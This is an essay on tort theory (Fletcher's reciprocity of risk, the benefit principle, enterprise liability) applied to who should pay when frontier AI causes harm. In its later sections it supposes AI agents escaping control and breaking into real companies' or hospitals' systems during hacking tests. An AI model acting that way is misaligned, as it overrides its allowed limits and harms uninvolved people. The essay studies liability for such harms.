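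The European Union has so far relied on product liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 9 December 2026, expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. The victim must still prove a defect, although courts may presume one in some circumstances. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have made it easier to prove fault and causation in negligence-type claims, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Neither text would have made developers liable merely because their activity was dangerous. Only natural persons can claim under the revised directive, so a company whose servers an AI agent had broken into would need another legal basis for its claim.

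## Does exposing others to an unusual risk create a duty to pay?

Courts can identify an abnormally dangerous activity without explaining why someone who carried it on carefully should pay for the harm. George Fletcher's *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972) contains probably the best-known explanation. Fletcher, an American law professor, thought the duty to pay came from an imbalance of risk. In his view, drivers endanger one another about equally, so they owe one another only care. A blaster endangers neighbours who don't put him at similar risk, so he must pay if he hurts them, even if he was careful. Hurd argues in *Nonreciprocal Risk Imposition, Unjust Enrichment, and the Foundations of Tort Law* (2003) that this theory is incoherent.

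### Equal security

Fletcher asks separately whether the victim has a right to compensation and whether it is fair to make this defendant pay it. He thinks a judge can answer both questions by looking at what the two parties did, without asking whether the activity is good for society.

Fletcher's answer to the first question starts from a right to equal security, meaning that everyone is entitled to as much safety from other people as is compatible with the same safety for everyone else. He modelled this on the philosopher John Rawls's principle that each person should have the most liberty compatible with a like liberty for all. Looking back at the article in *This Week's Citation Classic*, Fletcher (1986) contrasted what he called its Kantian basis with the utilitarian idea that a judge should do whatever produces the most benefit overall.

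Equal security still leaves people exposed to some risk from neighbours who keep dogs, light barbecues and let their children play outside. Fletcher calls such risks reciprocal when people expose one another to roughly the same amount of danger. Someone hurt by a reciprocal risk has to bear the loss, because he has been imposing similar risks on others. A nonreciprocal risk is greater than the risks the victim imposes in return, and of a different order. If it injures him, he has a right to compensation even if the defendant was careful and the activity was worthwhile.

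This explains quite a lot of law. In the version of the Restatement Fletcher read, aircraft owners were strictly liable when a plane fell on a house but not when two planes collided. He points out that houses do not endanger planes, whereas planes endanger each other. Keepers of wild animals are strictly liable because their animals are more dangerous than the dogs and cats most of their neighbours keep. Fletcher thinks *Rylands* would have been decided the other way in textile country, where the neighbours would have had reservoirs of their own.

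The theory also covers negligence. A driver who texts puts more risk on other drivers than they put on him, so he has to pay if he hits one of them. Fletcher sees negligence and strict liability as the same principle applied against different background risks. He compares a driver with other drivers, and a blaster with people going about their ordinary lives, who impose less risk than the blaster does even when he makes no mistake.

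The second question, whether this defendant should pay, depends on whether he has an excuse. Fletcher recognises two excuses, compulsion and unavoidable ignorance. In a New York case of 1941, a cab driver jumped out of his moving cab to escape a gunman, and the court did not hold him responsible for the danger to pedestrians. In another case, a man honked his horn in fog to warn a tug away from the shore, but the captain mistook the noise for a signal he was expecting, steered towards it and ran aground. Fletcher thinks it would have been unfair to make the driver or the man who honked pay. These excuses seldom help blasters, who choose to blast and know what explosives can do.

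### Two drivers and a quarry

Suppose two careful drivers each expose the other to a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of a serious injury that would cost the victim $100,000. Each driver then faces an expected loss of $10 a year. Under negligence, each bears their own loss. Under strict liability, each would instead expect to pay $10 a year for injuries to the other. Neither gains on average, and both may have to hire lawyers. Fletcher argues that strict liability would only replace the risk of personal loss with the risk of liability.

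Now suppose a quarry puts a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk of the same injury on each of 500 neighbours, who impose nothing comparable in return. On average, one neighbour is injured every two years, so the expected loss is $50,000 a year, or $100 for each neighbour. If the quarry is careful, the neighbours bear that loss under negligence, but the quarry bears it under strict liability. The payments do not cancel out here because the neighbours owe the quarry no comparable payments.

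Fletcher makes liability depend on whether people impose a danger on one another, not on how large the danger is. Suppose the 500 neighbours all drive, and each puts the same 1 in 10,000 risk on every other. Each of them then faces a risk of about 5 per cent a year from the other 499, and the village can expect about 25 injuries a year on its roads, fifty times as many as the quarry causes. Fletcher would still make the quarry pay for its one injury every two years and leave the careful drivers' victims to bear their own losses.

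### How to count the risks

Fletcher acknowledged that it is hard to decide which risks offset each other. He asked whether everyone in a district has to spray crops from the air before the risk becomes reciprocal, or whether half is enough. Even if the risk is always nonreciprocal towards someone who doesn't spray, a judge would still have to decide which other activities count as the same kind. Keeping a dog probably offsets keeping a cat. It is less clear whether riding a bicycle offsets driving a car, or whether playing baseball in the street offsets hunting quail in the woods behind one's house.

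Hurd thinks this difficulty is fatal. To decide whether a pit bull imposes a nonreciprocal risk on the man next door, a judge would have to add up all the ways each neighbour endangers the other. The man next door may keep only goldfish, but he may also have a tractor that could roll, a pond that could flood and a child with a boomerang. Hurd also sees no principled way to sort risks into kinds. Someone who keeps an ocelot, a wild cat that pounces from high places, creates "risks from above", but so do people who hang heavy safes over the pavement or play golf.

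The obvious reply is to compare risks by size rather than kind, for example by estimating each person's chance of seriously injuring the other within a year. The estimates would be rough, but the quarry's neighbours would need a very large number of boomerangs to pose a risk close to the quarry's, and we only need to identify large imbalances to apply a theory of strict liability for unusual dangers.

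Hurd also objects to measuring risk at all. If physical events are determined in advance, the safe will either fall or not, and a "10 per cent risk" describes only how much somebody knows. A judge therefore has to choose whose knowledge to use, and Hurd thinks any choice between the parties' own knowledge and God's would be morally arbitrary. This isn't a serious problem for Fletcher, because it applies equally to negligence. Judge Hand's formula also contains a probability, and courts routinely ask what a reasonable person in the defendant's position could have known. They could use the same standpoint to compare two people's risks.

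It is harder to decide whose risks to compare. Fletcher regards the risks of driving as reciprocal among drivers but not between drivers and pedestrians. That would make a careful driver liable to a pedestrian he hits, which is not the usual American rule. But many pedestrians also drive, and Fletcher admits that the case of a motorist run over while walking to his parked car puzzles him. One could pool the risks that people impose at different times. The motorist would then have no claim, but a pedestrian who has never driven would.

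This problem is worse when carelessness is common. Fletcher says that negligent driving might be reciprocal within the narrower community of people who drive negligently. Hurd infers that speeding on Californian freeways, or using a phone at the wheel, would not count as negligent on his theory because so many drivers do it. Similarly, if everyone in a village drove home drunk every Friday, the theory would not let any of them sue another. A defender of Fletcher could compare each driver's risk with the risk that drivers ought to impose on one another, not the risk they actually impose, so the drunk village would be compared with a sober one. But then somebody has to decide how much risk is reasonable, a question Fletcher had hoped to avoid.

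### Why a worthwhile risk should cost anything

Suppose the quarry's stone is worth far more to the region than $50,000 a year, and no further precaution is worth its cost. One might think that if the quarry is right to operate, it should not have to pay. Utilitarianism, at least, makes no moral distinction between exposing oneself to a danger for some advantage and exposing somebody else to it for the same purpose, according to the encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics*.

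Fletcher replies by comparing this to criminal law. Most people think it wrong to punish an innocent person, even if the punishment would usefully deter others. He thinks it is similarly wrong to leave an innocent victim uncompensated for a crushed leg because the region needs stone. He does not want to ban the quarry. Society may need some people to bear more risk than others, and compensation lets it have the activity without making them bear the losses. If paying would ruin a valuable business, Fletcher would still have the victims compensated, either by the business with a public subsidy or by the public directly.

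He finds support in *Vincent v Lake Erie Transportation Company*, a Minnesota case of 1910. A captain kept his ship tied to someone else's dock through a two-day storm because putting to sea would have been foolhardy. The ship battered the dock, causing $500 of damage. The court agreed that the captain had acted reasonably but still made the ship's owner pay. Hurd points out that the act that damaged the dock also saved the ship, whereas an airline gains nothing from a crash and a quarry gains nothing from a rock that lands on a neighbour. The case shows that someone can owe compensation for harm done by a justified act, but not that everyone who takes a justified risk must pay for the harm that results.

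A right not to be exposed to risk would forbid even driving to the shops, but without such a right it is hard to explain what is wrong with playing Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger when the chamber turns out to be empty. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked how slight a probability of harm could violate someone's rights. One solution is to set a threshold below which a risk violates no right. Another is to permit risks that infringe the right but require those who impose them to pay compensation for every infringement. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* finds serious practical problems with both.

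The quarry shows a problem with each. If the threshold were 1 in 1,000, the quarry could lower its risk to 1 in 1,001 and owe nothing, although the expected number of injuries would hardly change. If every infringement created a debt, the 500 drivers would constantly owe one another money. Reciprocity avoids some of these problems because ordinary risks cancel out and people pay only for the excess, but judges would still have to decide how much excess is enough to require payment.

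The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson takes a related approach, starting from a right not to be exposed to risk. He allows an exception when the exposure is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. The drivers could defend their arrangement on those terms, since each accepts danger from the others and gets to drive. The quarry would find this harder unless it offered its neighbours something in return, which might include a promise to pay for injuries.

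Contractualists, who hold that an act must be justifiable to each person it affects, disagree about whether to judge this before or after the outcome is known. Before the blast, the quarry can tell every neighbour that the risk is only 1 in 1,000, but afterwards it has to justify the blast to a particular person in hospital. *The Luckless and the Doomed* (2018) defends the second approach as tenable but concedes that it seems to prohibit many valuable activities. Compensation would help, because a neighbour with a crushed leg has a weaker complaint if the quarry pays for his treatment and lost wages. The philosopher Endörfer thinks that banning highly beneficial activities would mean losing a great deal and is implausible, and that requiring payment for the resulting harm could be an important part of a compromise.

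None of this proves that the imbalance of risk creates the duty. Slavny, in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, looks for a moral rationale in fairness, standing and causation and finds no compelling one. He concludes that two other considerations override nonreciprocity: how far either party could have avoided the risk, and who benefits. For example, someone who built a house beside a quarry last year to get a cheap plot seems to have a different claim from a neighbour who has lived there since before the quarry opened, though both impose the same risk on the quarry. Keating (2000), in *Distributive and Corrective Justice*, also treats fairness in accident law as largely a matter of sharing the burdens and benefits of risky activities. But Slavny's two factors look more like reasons to adjust Fletcher's answer than reasons to ignore the imbalance, because both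 become pressing only when one person has put another in danger.

### Risk or harm?

Hurd has a further objection, probably the best one. If the quarry wrongs its neighbours by reducing their security, it wrongs all 500 of them on the day it opens. It therefore ought to pay each of them the same amount for the risk, $100 a year in the example, whether or not anyone gets hurt. The neighbour who loses the use of her leg would get only her $100, though she could in theory have spent it on insurance. Hurd concludes that Fletcher's theory is an argument for taxing risks and abolishing tort law as we know it.

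Hurd then denies that a bare risk is a harm. If someone walks under a hanging safe that doesn't fall, and she never learns it was there, it is hard to say how her life has gone worse. Tort law fits Hurd's view to the extent that courts rarely award damages for risk alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Tort Law* (2003) gives the example of two reckless drivers, only one of whom hits anybody. Both have breached a duty, but only the one who caused damage has to pay for it.

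Fletcher can avoid this conclusion by making a weaker claim, that reciprocity determines who bears an injury once it happens. He does not need to treat risk itself as an invisible injury. On this reading, anyone who injures another person starts out owing something, but is excused if the victim was imposing a similar risk on him. That fits Fletcher's own remark that his theory is meant to separate violations of people's interests from the background risks they have to put up with. But the imbalance of risk then no longer creates the duty to pay by itself. It removes a reason for leaving the loss with the victim, and the duty also depends on the injurer having caused the harm.

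The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the result in terms of duties. A motorist has a duty not to harm people by driving carelessly, whereas a blaster has a duty not to harm them by blasting, so a careful blaster who injures somebody has failed in his duty even though he deserves no blame. The entry admits that this does not explain why the blaster's duty is stricter, but suggests that the harm is sometimes likely or large enough to make it so. But the 500 drivers caused far more harm than the quarry, so size cannot be the whole explanation, and reciprocity may be what is missing.

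### Strangers, users and rivals

Frontier developers most resemble the quarry when they endanger people who never use their models. For example, an escaped agent might shut down a hospital's computers and stop a patient's treatment. The patient has no agents of her own and could not endanger the developer in a similar way, so on Fletcher's theory she should not have to prove that the developer was careless. Weil's comparison of AI with a pet tiger fits this case well. His comparison with an SUV does too, although it fit the legal test poorly. Hurd lists driving an SUV as a nonreciprocal risk, since a large car does more damage to a small one than it suffers, but one whose benefits may still outweigh the harm.

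But nobody knows how big the risk to the patient is. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer put a one in a million yearly risk of serious injury on each of eight billion people. That is a thousand times smaller than the risk to each of the quarry's neighbours, and a hundred times smaller than the risk one driver in the example puts on another, but it would mean 8,000 injuries a year. A judge who looked only at the danger to each victim might see the developer as less of a threat than a single motorist. Fletcher's method of comparing two parties at a time was designed for neighbours, and it can miss a danger that someone spreads thinly over very many people.

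A supporter could say that the patient poses practically no risk to the developer, so even a one-in-a-million risk to the patient is out of proportion. This would make the theory very broad. Power stations and airlines also impose small risks on strangers who pose no similar risk to them, and Fletcher includes air pollution, oil spills and ordinary driving among nonreciprocal risks. Someone who wants strict liability for AI on this ground should be prepared to accept it for many older technologies.

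The theory would not cover everything that contains AI, either. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) opposes across-the-board strict liability because AI activities differ too much in risk, and gives an AI-enabled treadmill as an example. A treadmill adds little to the dangers that households already impose on one another, so Fletcher's test would leave it to negligence law. *Just Strict Liability* also argues from justice, but on the ground that people wrong others when they hand over tasks to things that cannot care about anybody, such as dynamite or AI. That argument seems to cover the treadmill as well as the hacking agent, which is a reason to prefer a theory based on the amount of danger.

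A blaster doesn't know which rock will hit which roof, but his ignorance of the details is no excuse. AI developers might also plead unavoidable ignorance, since OpenAI and Anthropic did not expect their agents to reach real systems. But developers have publicly warned about agents, so they know about the general danger. The excuse would be stronger for a kind of harm that nobody had thought of. Fletcher reads another mink case this way, in which blasting in Utah frightened mothers into killing 230 of their young.

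For users, the answer depends on what they are using. Someone who has a chatbot write letters endangers the developer no more than a non-user does, so using the product does not make the risk reciprocal. It may still weaken the user's claim, because Fletcher sets aside injuries between parties who deal with each other in a market. Manufacturers can build the cost of liability into their prices, which turns compensation into something like insurance. That reasoning applies to a user hurt by a product he pays for, but not to a stranger hurt by the user's agent.

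Fletcher discusses a similar three-party case, *Elmore v American Motors* (1969), in which the Supreme Court of California allowed bystanders hurt by a defective car to sue its manufacturer. Fletcher thought the real issue was whether motorists as a group should pay more for their cars to cover injuries to people outside them. He justified the higher price by arguing that motoring imposes a nonreciprocal risk on pedestrians. Making a developer pay when a customer's AI agent attacks a stranger would similarly raise the price for all customers, who together create the danger.

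Rival developers have the weakest claim. If OpenAI's agents broke into Anthropic's servers during a test, Anthropic would have to prove negligence, because both companies run hacking tests that could harm the other, like two planes in the same air lane. This assumes that the companies impose roughly equal risks, and a small laboratory running ten agents could object to being compared with one running hundreds. As in the example of the drunken village, if competition led every developer to skip the same safeguard, a judge who used the industry's actual conduct as the baseline would find that none of them had a claim against the others. The hospital patient's claim would be unaffected, because she is not part of the industry.

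### If the developer is in danger too

AI developers sometimes warn of accidents that would kill their own staff along with everyone else. This risk might seem reciprocal, because the people who create it are also exposed to it.

A developer's own exposure to the risk it creates does not make that risk reciprocal, because reciprocity requires the victims to endanger the developer. Suppose the quarry's owner lives on the site and faces the same 1 in 1,000 risk as his neighbours. They still do nothing to endanger him, and he alone chose to run the risk, for the sake of his business. His presence may reassure them that he takes the danger seriously, but he might also be unusually reckless or wrong about how dangerous the quarry is.

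A utilitarian simply adds the owner's exposure to the total harm. If we start from rights instead, the owner's consent to a danger does not count as consent on behalf of 500 other people, let alone eight billion.

The risk of catastrophe is reciprocal among AI developers, since any of them might cause one. That could explain why a developer has no complaint against a rival that takes the same risk, but it doesn't answer the complaints of outsiders, who impose no such risk in return. A large enough catastrophe might also leave nobody to pay or be paid. *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* treats it as wrong to impose a risk of more harm than anyone could realistically repair, which is a reason not to take the risk at all.

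### When most people run agents

Fletcher's theory explains why American law exempts activities in common usage. If only a few people do something dangerous, their victims probably don't do it, but as more people take it up, more of the victims impose the same risk on others. When few people owned cars, a motorist imposed a risk on pedestrians and horse riders that they did not impose on him. Once most adults drove, the person he was likely to hit was often another driver.

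The same could happen with capable agents. If nearly every household and office ran one, and each agent had about the same small chance of damaging a stranger's files, the owners would be in the position of the two drivers. Strict liability would mostly have them pass money back and forth. Fletcher would think each owner was allowed to impose the risk in exchange for accepting it from others, not that the danger mattered less because it had become common.

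But the exchange is fair only if people get something in return for their exposure. Fletcher describes victims of reciprocal risks as having waived some of their security to pursue a riskier activity. That is plausible for someone who buys a sports car, but less so for someone who starts running an agent because his employer demands it or because he needs one to defend his computer against everyone else's. Some people will have no agent at all, and like pedestrians among drivers, they would bear the risk without imposing it on others. If they were counted as participants because most of their neighbours have agents, they would lose their claim to compensation because of other people's choices.

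Even if nearly everyone ran an AI agent, a household with one older model could not impose as much risk on a company as the company imposes on the household by testing hundreds of its newest agents on hacking tasks, so Fletcher's reason for exempting common activities would not cover those tests.

Reciprocal risks also even out only if they are small and frequent enough. Two neighbours who occasionally break each other's windows will probably have lost about the same amount after twenty years. The 500 drivers will not, because some will be badly hurt and others will never have an accident, so they need insurance to spread the losses. When an accident might happen only once and injure thousands of people, the victims gain little from the fact that their own agents could have caused the same harm.

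## Must those who profit from a danger bear its losses?

The benefit principle holds that whoever gains from a risky activity should bear its losses. On this view, a quarry that endangers its neighbours should pay for the damage it causes because it profits from the stone, which is a simpler reason than any comparison of risks. People who agree about little else in tort law accept some version of the principle, probably because it seems unfair for one person to keep the profits while another pays for the damage. They disagree about what counts as a gain and how many activities the principle covers.

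### Sparks on the highway

The classic English case is *Powell v Fall* (Court of Appeal, 1880). The defendant drove a steam traction engine along a public road, and although he managed it with all reasonable care, its sparks set fire to a haystack on neighbouring land. He conceded that judge-made law was against him but argued that a statute protected him. The judges found no exemption in the statute and made him pay.

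Lord Justice Bramwell also thought it just that someone who uses a dangerous machine should pay for the damage it does. If the machine earns enough to cover the damage, he reasoned, its owner can afford to pay, and if it doesn't, it does the public more harm than good and its use ought to stop. Either way, he saw no reason to leave the loss with the farmer. In *Bamford v Turnley* (1862), he had similarly argued that if a railway company would not run a train that burned down a wood that the company owned, the train is no more worth running when somebody else owns the wood.

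English law did not always follow his view. Where Parliament had authorised a railway to run locomotives, a farmer whose crops were set alight by their sparks normally had to prove negligence. Wilde's *Railway Sparks* identifies the need to fit spark arresters as one of the main arguments in those cases. So a farmer's rights depended on whether the sparks came from a train or a traction engine, although the owners of both ran them for profit. In 1905 Parliament let farmers recover from railways without proving negligence, but only for claims of up to £100.

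### Profit or danger

As French industry mechanised in the nineteenth century, injured workers found it hard to prove that their employers were at fault. In 1897 two legal scholars, Raymond Saleilles and Louis Josserand, proposed "objective" liability, which did not depend on fault. According to UNJF, a French provider of online law courses, they wanted to establish it by giving general force to a sentence in the Civil Code about responsibility for things in one's keeping, which lawyers had treated as having no effect of its own. The Académie des sciences, belles-lettres et arts de Lyon credits Josserand with the point that whoever holds a dangerous thing can insure against the damage it does.

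French lawyers came to distinguish two reasons for this kind of liability. The first is that a person who profits from an activity should bear its losses. *La responsabilité du fait des choses inanimées* says this reason is usually applied to employers, who must bear the consequences of a servant's work because they profit from it. The second is "created risk", under which a person answers for a danger because he created it, whether or not he gains by it. Both reasons apply to the quarry, but only created risk applies to a man who keeps dynamite in his shed and gains nothing from it.

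The rule that French courts developed from the 1930 delivery truck case depends on who controls the thing, so it is closer to created risk than to profit. Created risk is also easier to apply, since a judge does not have to find out who gained. But it does less to explain why the person who created a risk should pay when he was careful. The answer "because he created it" adds little, whereas the profit version at least points to something unfair about leaving the loss where it fell.

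### Accidents as a cost of business

The most careful modern version of the profit argument is the American law professor Gregory Keating's theory of enterprise liability. In *The Theory of Enterprise Liability and Common Law Strict Liability*, Keating (2001) traces it to the workers' compensation laws of about 1900, which made employers pay for injuries at work regardless of fault. In 1914 the legal scholar Jeremiah Smith predicted that these laws would unsettle the rest of tort law. They made it hard to explain why a worker hurt by an exploding boiler could be compensated without proving fault when a passer-by hurt by the same boiler could not.

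Under enterprise liability, an activity should bear its characteristic accident costs, and those costs should fall on the people who gain from the activity instead of on the victim or unrelated people. Keating (1997), in *The Idea of Fairness in the Law of Enterprise Liability*, argues for this by starting from harm rather than risk. A small risk rarely stops anyone from living the life he wants, but a crushed leg may, even if the risk was reasonable. Fletcher had said that strict liability between people who endanger one another merely replaces the risk of injury with the risk of being sued. Keating accepts this when the injurer would have to bear the whole loss alone. But if the injurer can spread the loss over everyone who gains from the activity, strict liability replaces one person's ruinous loss with a minor expense for each of them.

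He concludes that if an enterprise can spread the cost of its accidents over those who benefit from the risks, it may reasonably go on imposing the risks that remain after due care, but it cannot reasonably refuse to pay for the injuries characteristic of those risks. Suppose the quarry sells 100,000 tonnes of stone a year and its accidents cost $50,000 a year on average. It could cover that cost by charging 50 cents more a tonne. A builder would hardly notice the increase, whereas a neighbour who has to bear the cost of her own injury loses $100,000.

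Keating takes the word "characteristic" from Judge Henry Friendly's opinion in a 1968 case about a drunken sailor. Seaman Lane was returning to his Coast Guard ship, which was in a floating dry dock in Brooklyn, when on a whim he turned three valve wheels and flooded the tanks on one side of the dock. The ship slid off its blocks, and parts of the dock sank. Friendly doubted that making the government pay would prevent such accidents, since the dock's owner could more easily have put locks on the valves, and he did not think it enough that the government could afford to pay. He held the government liable because a crew crossing a dock to and from its ship will predictably do some damage. If Lane had set fire to the bar where he had been drinking, the government would have owed nothing, because that risk was no different from those of ordinary life in the community. *Enterprise Liability*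 (Keating 2023) adds that the individual who happened to inflict such losses should not bear them either, so it would also be unfair to make Lane pay for the dock out of his wages.

Losses are easiest to spread when accidents are frequent enough to be predictable. A company that fills millions of Coke bottles knows that some will burst. But a man who hits a bystander with a stick while separating two fighting dogs, as in a Massachusetts case of 1850, may never injure anyone again, and he has no customers to share the loss. Insurers can spread such losses by collecting a small premium from every dog owner, but only if they can estimate the risk, if selling and administering the policies doesn't cost too much, and if most owners buy one. Keating accepts the surprising consequence that a person's moral responsibility for an accident can depend on whether there is an insurance market.

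It is therefore important to keep loss-spreading separate from the benefit principle. The village of 500 drivers has about 25 injuries a year, at $100,000 each. If drivers were strictly liable and all bought liability insurance, each would pay about $5,000 a year. Under negligence, they could spread the same losses by insuring themselves against being hurt, again for about $5,000 each. So being able to spread a loss is a reason for some kind of insurance, but not necessarily for liability. The benefit principle is about who should pay the premium. If the quarry's neighbours insure themselves, each pays $100 a year so that other people can have cheaper stone.

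Many scholars have defended enterprise liability without appealing to fairness. Rabin's *Some Thoughts on the Ideology of Enterprise Liability* describes George Priest's well-known account, in which enterprises should pay because they are better than victims at spreading risks and responding to incentives for safety. Judges seem to think differently. Keating cites a study of product liability decisions in which courts relied on fairness more often than on efficiency, but had more trouble explaining why fairness supported the result.

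### A bad year, a clinic, a flooded basement and a tiger

Suppose the price of stone collapses, and the quarry loses money in the year that a rock crushes a neighbour's leg. It would be absurd if her claim to compensation depended on the price of stone. Bramwell would say that a quarry that cannot cover its costs should close, but she would still need someone to pay for her injury. A supporter of the benefit principle could reply that the owner was hoping for a profit and should take the bad outcomes along with the good. This is plausible, but it bases the duty on seeking a gain rather than making one. Other people may have gained even though the owner did not, including the workers who earned wages and the builders who bought the stone for less than it cost to produce.

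The appeal to profit also has trouble explaining how much a firm should pay. Suppose a firm makes $10,000 from a blast that does $200,000 of damage. If the complaint is that it enriched itself at its neighbour's expense, the firm could answer it by handing over the $10,000. To get the other $190,000, the neighbour needs the stronger claim that anyone who pursues a gain must bear all the resulting losses. That may be right, but it is closer to an argument about creating risk than to one about profit.

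A charity that blasts rock to build a road to a remote clinic is a harder case. It has no shareholders, its donors get only satisfaction, and most of the benefit goes to patients who may be very poor. If the blasting wrecks a house, the benefit principle seems to imply that the patients should pay for it, which few people would want. Created risk gives a better answer, since the charity decided to blast. Most of us would probably want the charity to pay out of its donations, even though people who gained nothing would then bear the loss.

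Public bodies fit the principle better, because they can collect money from the people they serve. In 1919 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, held the state liable without fault after grenades stored at a fort near Paris exploded. *Conditions et limites de la responsabilité pour risque* (2014) describes this kind of liability as covering chance accidents near buildings that are more prone to them than others. The army made no profit from its grenades, but the whole country arguably gained from being defended. If so, it was fair for taxpayers to bear the loss rather than whoever happened to live beside the fort.

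A victim may also share in the gains. In *Lubin v Iowa City* (1964), a city waterworks left its iron pipes six feet underground until they burst, because this was cheaper than inspecting and replacing them. The Supreme Court of Iowa made the city pay for the damage, so that the cost would fall on all the customers who enjoyed the savings. If there were 10,000 customers, and one had $20,000 of damage when his basement flooded, his fair share of the loss would be $2, like everyone else's. He would still have a claim to the other $19,998, even though he had benefited a little from the savings.

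Finally, a man may keep a tiger only for pleasure. If his pleasure counts as a gain, so does the pleasure of a Sunday drive, and the principle covers nearly everything people do on purpose. If only money counts, he owes nothing under the principle, although wild animals are one of the oldest examples of strict liability. Keating's theory helps little here, because a single tiger owner has no customers and may not find an insurer. Keating would leave such isolated risks to Fletcher's test of reciprocity, which explains well why the tiger's owner is liable.

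### Is every business a blaster?

The benefit principle does even less to explain why strict liability is confined to a few activities. A parcel company profits from its vans, knows that careful drivers will injure some people every year, and could recover the cost by adding a few pennies to each delivery. It meets Keating's conditions at least as well as a blasting firm. But American law holds the blasting firm liable even without fault, while the parcel company owes nothing if its drivers were careful.

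Supporters of enterprise liability have mostly concluded that the law is too narrow. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who gave the theory its economic form in 1961, thought it did not justify exempting activities in common usage. Keating points out that judges who accept the theory also apply strict liability more broadly. In *Siegler v Kuhlman* (1972), a case about a petrol tanker in Washington State, one judge wrote that the haulier could spread the loss among its customers, who benefited from this dangerous use of the roads. In *Chavez v Southern Pacific* (1976), a railway argued that it should not be strictly liable for carrying bombs because the law obliged it to carry them. The federal court disagreed because the loss needed to be spread whether or not the state had authorised the shipment.

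Neither argument depends on petrol or bombs being unusually dangerous. The decision in *Lubin* does not depend on unusual danger either, since the court did not try to classify waterworks as abnormally dangerous. The House of Lords reached the opposite result about a burst water pipe in *Transco*, partly because it regarded piped water as an ordinary use of land. Someone who believes in the benefit principle should think the Iowa court in *Lubin* was right.

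Keating holds an enterprise liable only for risks that differ from those of ordinary community life. That would excuse the parcel company if an employee on his lunch break dropped a bottle on someone's foot, but not if one of its vans ran somebody over. So the benefit principle can support strict liability for blasting, but explaining why the law imposes it on blasting and not on deliveries requires a second ground, such as unusual danger.

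### Abbas on careful companies

Abbas, in *Corporations Choose Differently*, accepts that the principle applies to all businesses and tries to show that this is fair. Abbas argues that a business is morally responsible for compensating the people its activities harm, even if it took reasonable precautions. Opponents say that responsibility requires choice, and that someone who takes precautions has chosen not to harm anyone. Abbas agrees that responsibility requires choice but denies that careful businesses have chosen not to harm anyone.

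The argument depends on how companies make decisions. Investors want high returns with little variation, a tradeoff commonly measured by the Sharpe ratio. Well-established trades have low risks, but competition drives down their prices and profits. Companies that want higher profits have to innovate, and nobody yet knows how to make a new technology fully safe. Large companies also repeat the same activities so often that even unlikely accidents eventually happen. Since managers estimate these costs in advance, Abbas thinks they know that some people will get hurt and choose to go ahead.

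Abbas illustrates this with a company that wants to extract gas by fracking, which can cause earthquakes that no available precaution would prevent. The safe return is 2 per cent. In one version, the company owns the surrounding land and would suffer the damage itself. It expects a return of 8 per cent with a standard deviation of 6, so the Sharpe ratio is (8 − 2) / 6 = 1, which the managers judge too low to drill. In the other version, the land belongs to other people, and the company would owe them nothing unless it was negligent. Its expected return rises to 10 per cent and the standard deviation falls to 4, so the ratio rises to (10 − 2) / 4 = 2 and the managers decide to drill.

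Nothing about the earthquakes has changed except who suffers them. Abbas concludes that the company is using its neighbours as a mere means to profit, and that it must compensate them to avoid this. It is Bramwell's burning wood again, with the finance added. (The standard deviations subtract so neatly only if earthquake losses rise and fall exactly in step with the company's other risks, but the argument needs only that drilling looks safer when someone else takes the damage.)

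Keating rejects a similar argument about manufacturers. The American Law Institute's drafters had suggested that there is an element of deliberation in the injuries manufacturers cause, because they decide how much to spend on quality control knowing that some faulty products will get through. One drafter compared this to shooting into a crowd. Keating replies that shooting into a crowd is obviously wrong, whereas we want to know why a manufacturer that spent a reasonable amount on safety should owe anything.

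A company that foresaw the accidents cannot claim to be surprised by them, but foresight alone does not oblige it to pay. Abbas's answer to Keating is that the company owes compensation because it keeps the gains and leaves the losses to others. But then the duty rests mostly on the benefit principle, and the account of how companies choose only removes an excuse. It is also unclear why the argument should stop at businesses. A health ministry or a charity that builds a hospital can estimate how many people the construction lorries will injure, so it should pay too if foresight is what matters. If profit matters instead, a company should have to pay even if it never made such an estimate.

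AI developers fit Abbas's description unusually well. They innovate quickly, operate at very large scale and publish long lists of the harms they expect, such as the 93 pages in Anthropic's filing. But Abbas sets aside harms that nobody could have foreseen, and some of the worst accidents with a new kind of AI system might be unforeseeable.

### Who gains from frontier AI?

Several groups gain from frontier AI. Shareholders gain if the developer becomes more valuable, which can happen while it loses money every year, and staff gain through their pay and any shares they own. Customers gain when a model is worth more to them than they pay for it. People who use a free chatbot may gain without paying the developer anything, and so may the public, through medical research or better software.

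Revenue is therefore a poor measure of who benefits. It also differs from profit, since a developer can take in billions of dollars and spend even more on computers. Journalists often report a young company's revenue at an annual rate, usually by multiplying up a recent month or quarter. That rate is not what the company earned over the past year, and it can mislead if sales are growing quickly or a large customer is about to leave. Figures from unnamed sources are also less reliable than audited accounts.

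For ordinary accidents this hardly matters, because a developer with large sales can spread the cost whether or not it makes a profit. Suppose it sells $30 billion of access a year and its agents do $300 million of damage to strangers. A price rise of 1 per cent would cover the damage if customers kept buying, which is more likely if competitors face the same liability and have to raise their prices too. If customers leave, shareholders and staff bear more of the loss, which is consistent with the benefit principle because they gain as well. Nozick similarly thought that airports, airlines and ultimately passengers should bear the cost of aircraft noise.

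Abbas is too quick to expect customers to pay higher prices for anything worth more to society than it costs. They will pay only what it is worth to them, so the price does not reflect its benefits to everyone else. Some economists therefore worry that full liability would discourage useful work, though that concern is about incentives rather than fairness.

Keating's theory would cover break-ins during internal tests, even though they bring in no revenue directly. A developer tests hacking agents as part of building and selling models, and an agent attacking a real company instead of a simulated one is a characteristic accident of such tests, just as damage done by drunken sailors was characteristic of shore leave. By contrast, the developer would owe nothing if one of its engineers crashed a car on the way to a party. Hugging Face would still have a claim even though it makes its living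 from other people's AI, just as the flooded householder still had one even though he bought cheap water.

The theory works much less well for a very large accident. Damage of $3 trillion would equal a century of the developer's sales at $30 billion a year. Insurers also rely on losses being independent, which is why Keating gives earthquakes as an example of a risk that is hard to insure. Millions of copies of one model that share a flaw could likewise all fail on the same day. Keating's conclusion depends on the enterprise being able to spread the loss, so his argument for strict liability gets weaker as the accident gets larger, even though the victims of the largest accidents would most need compensation.

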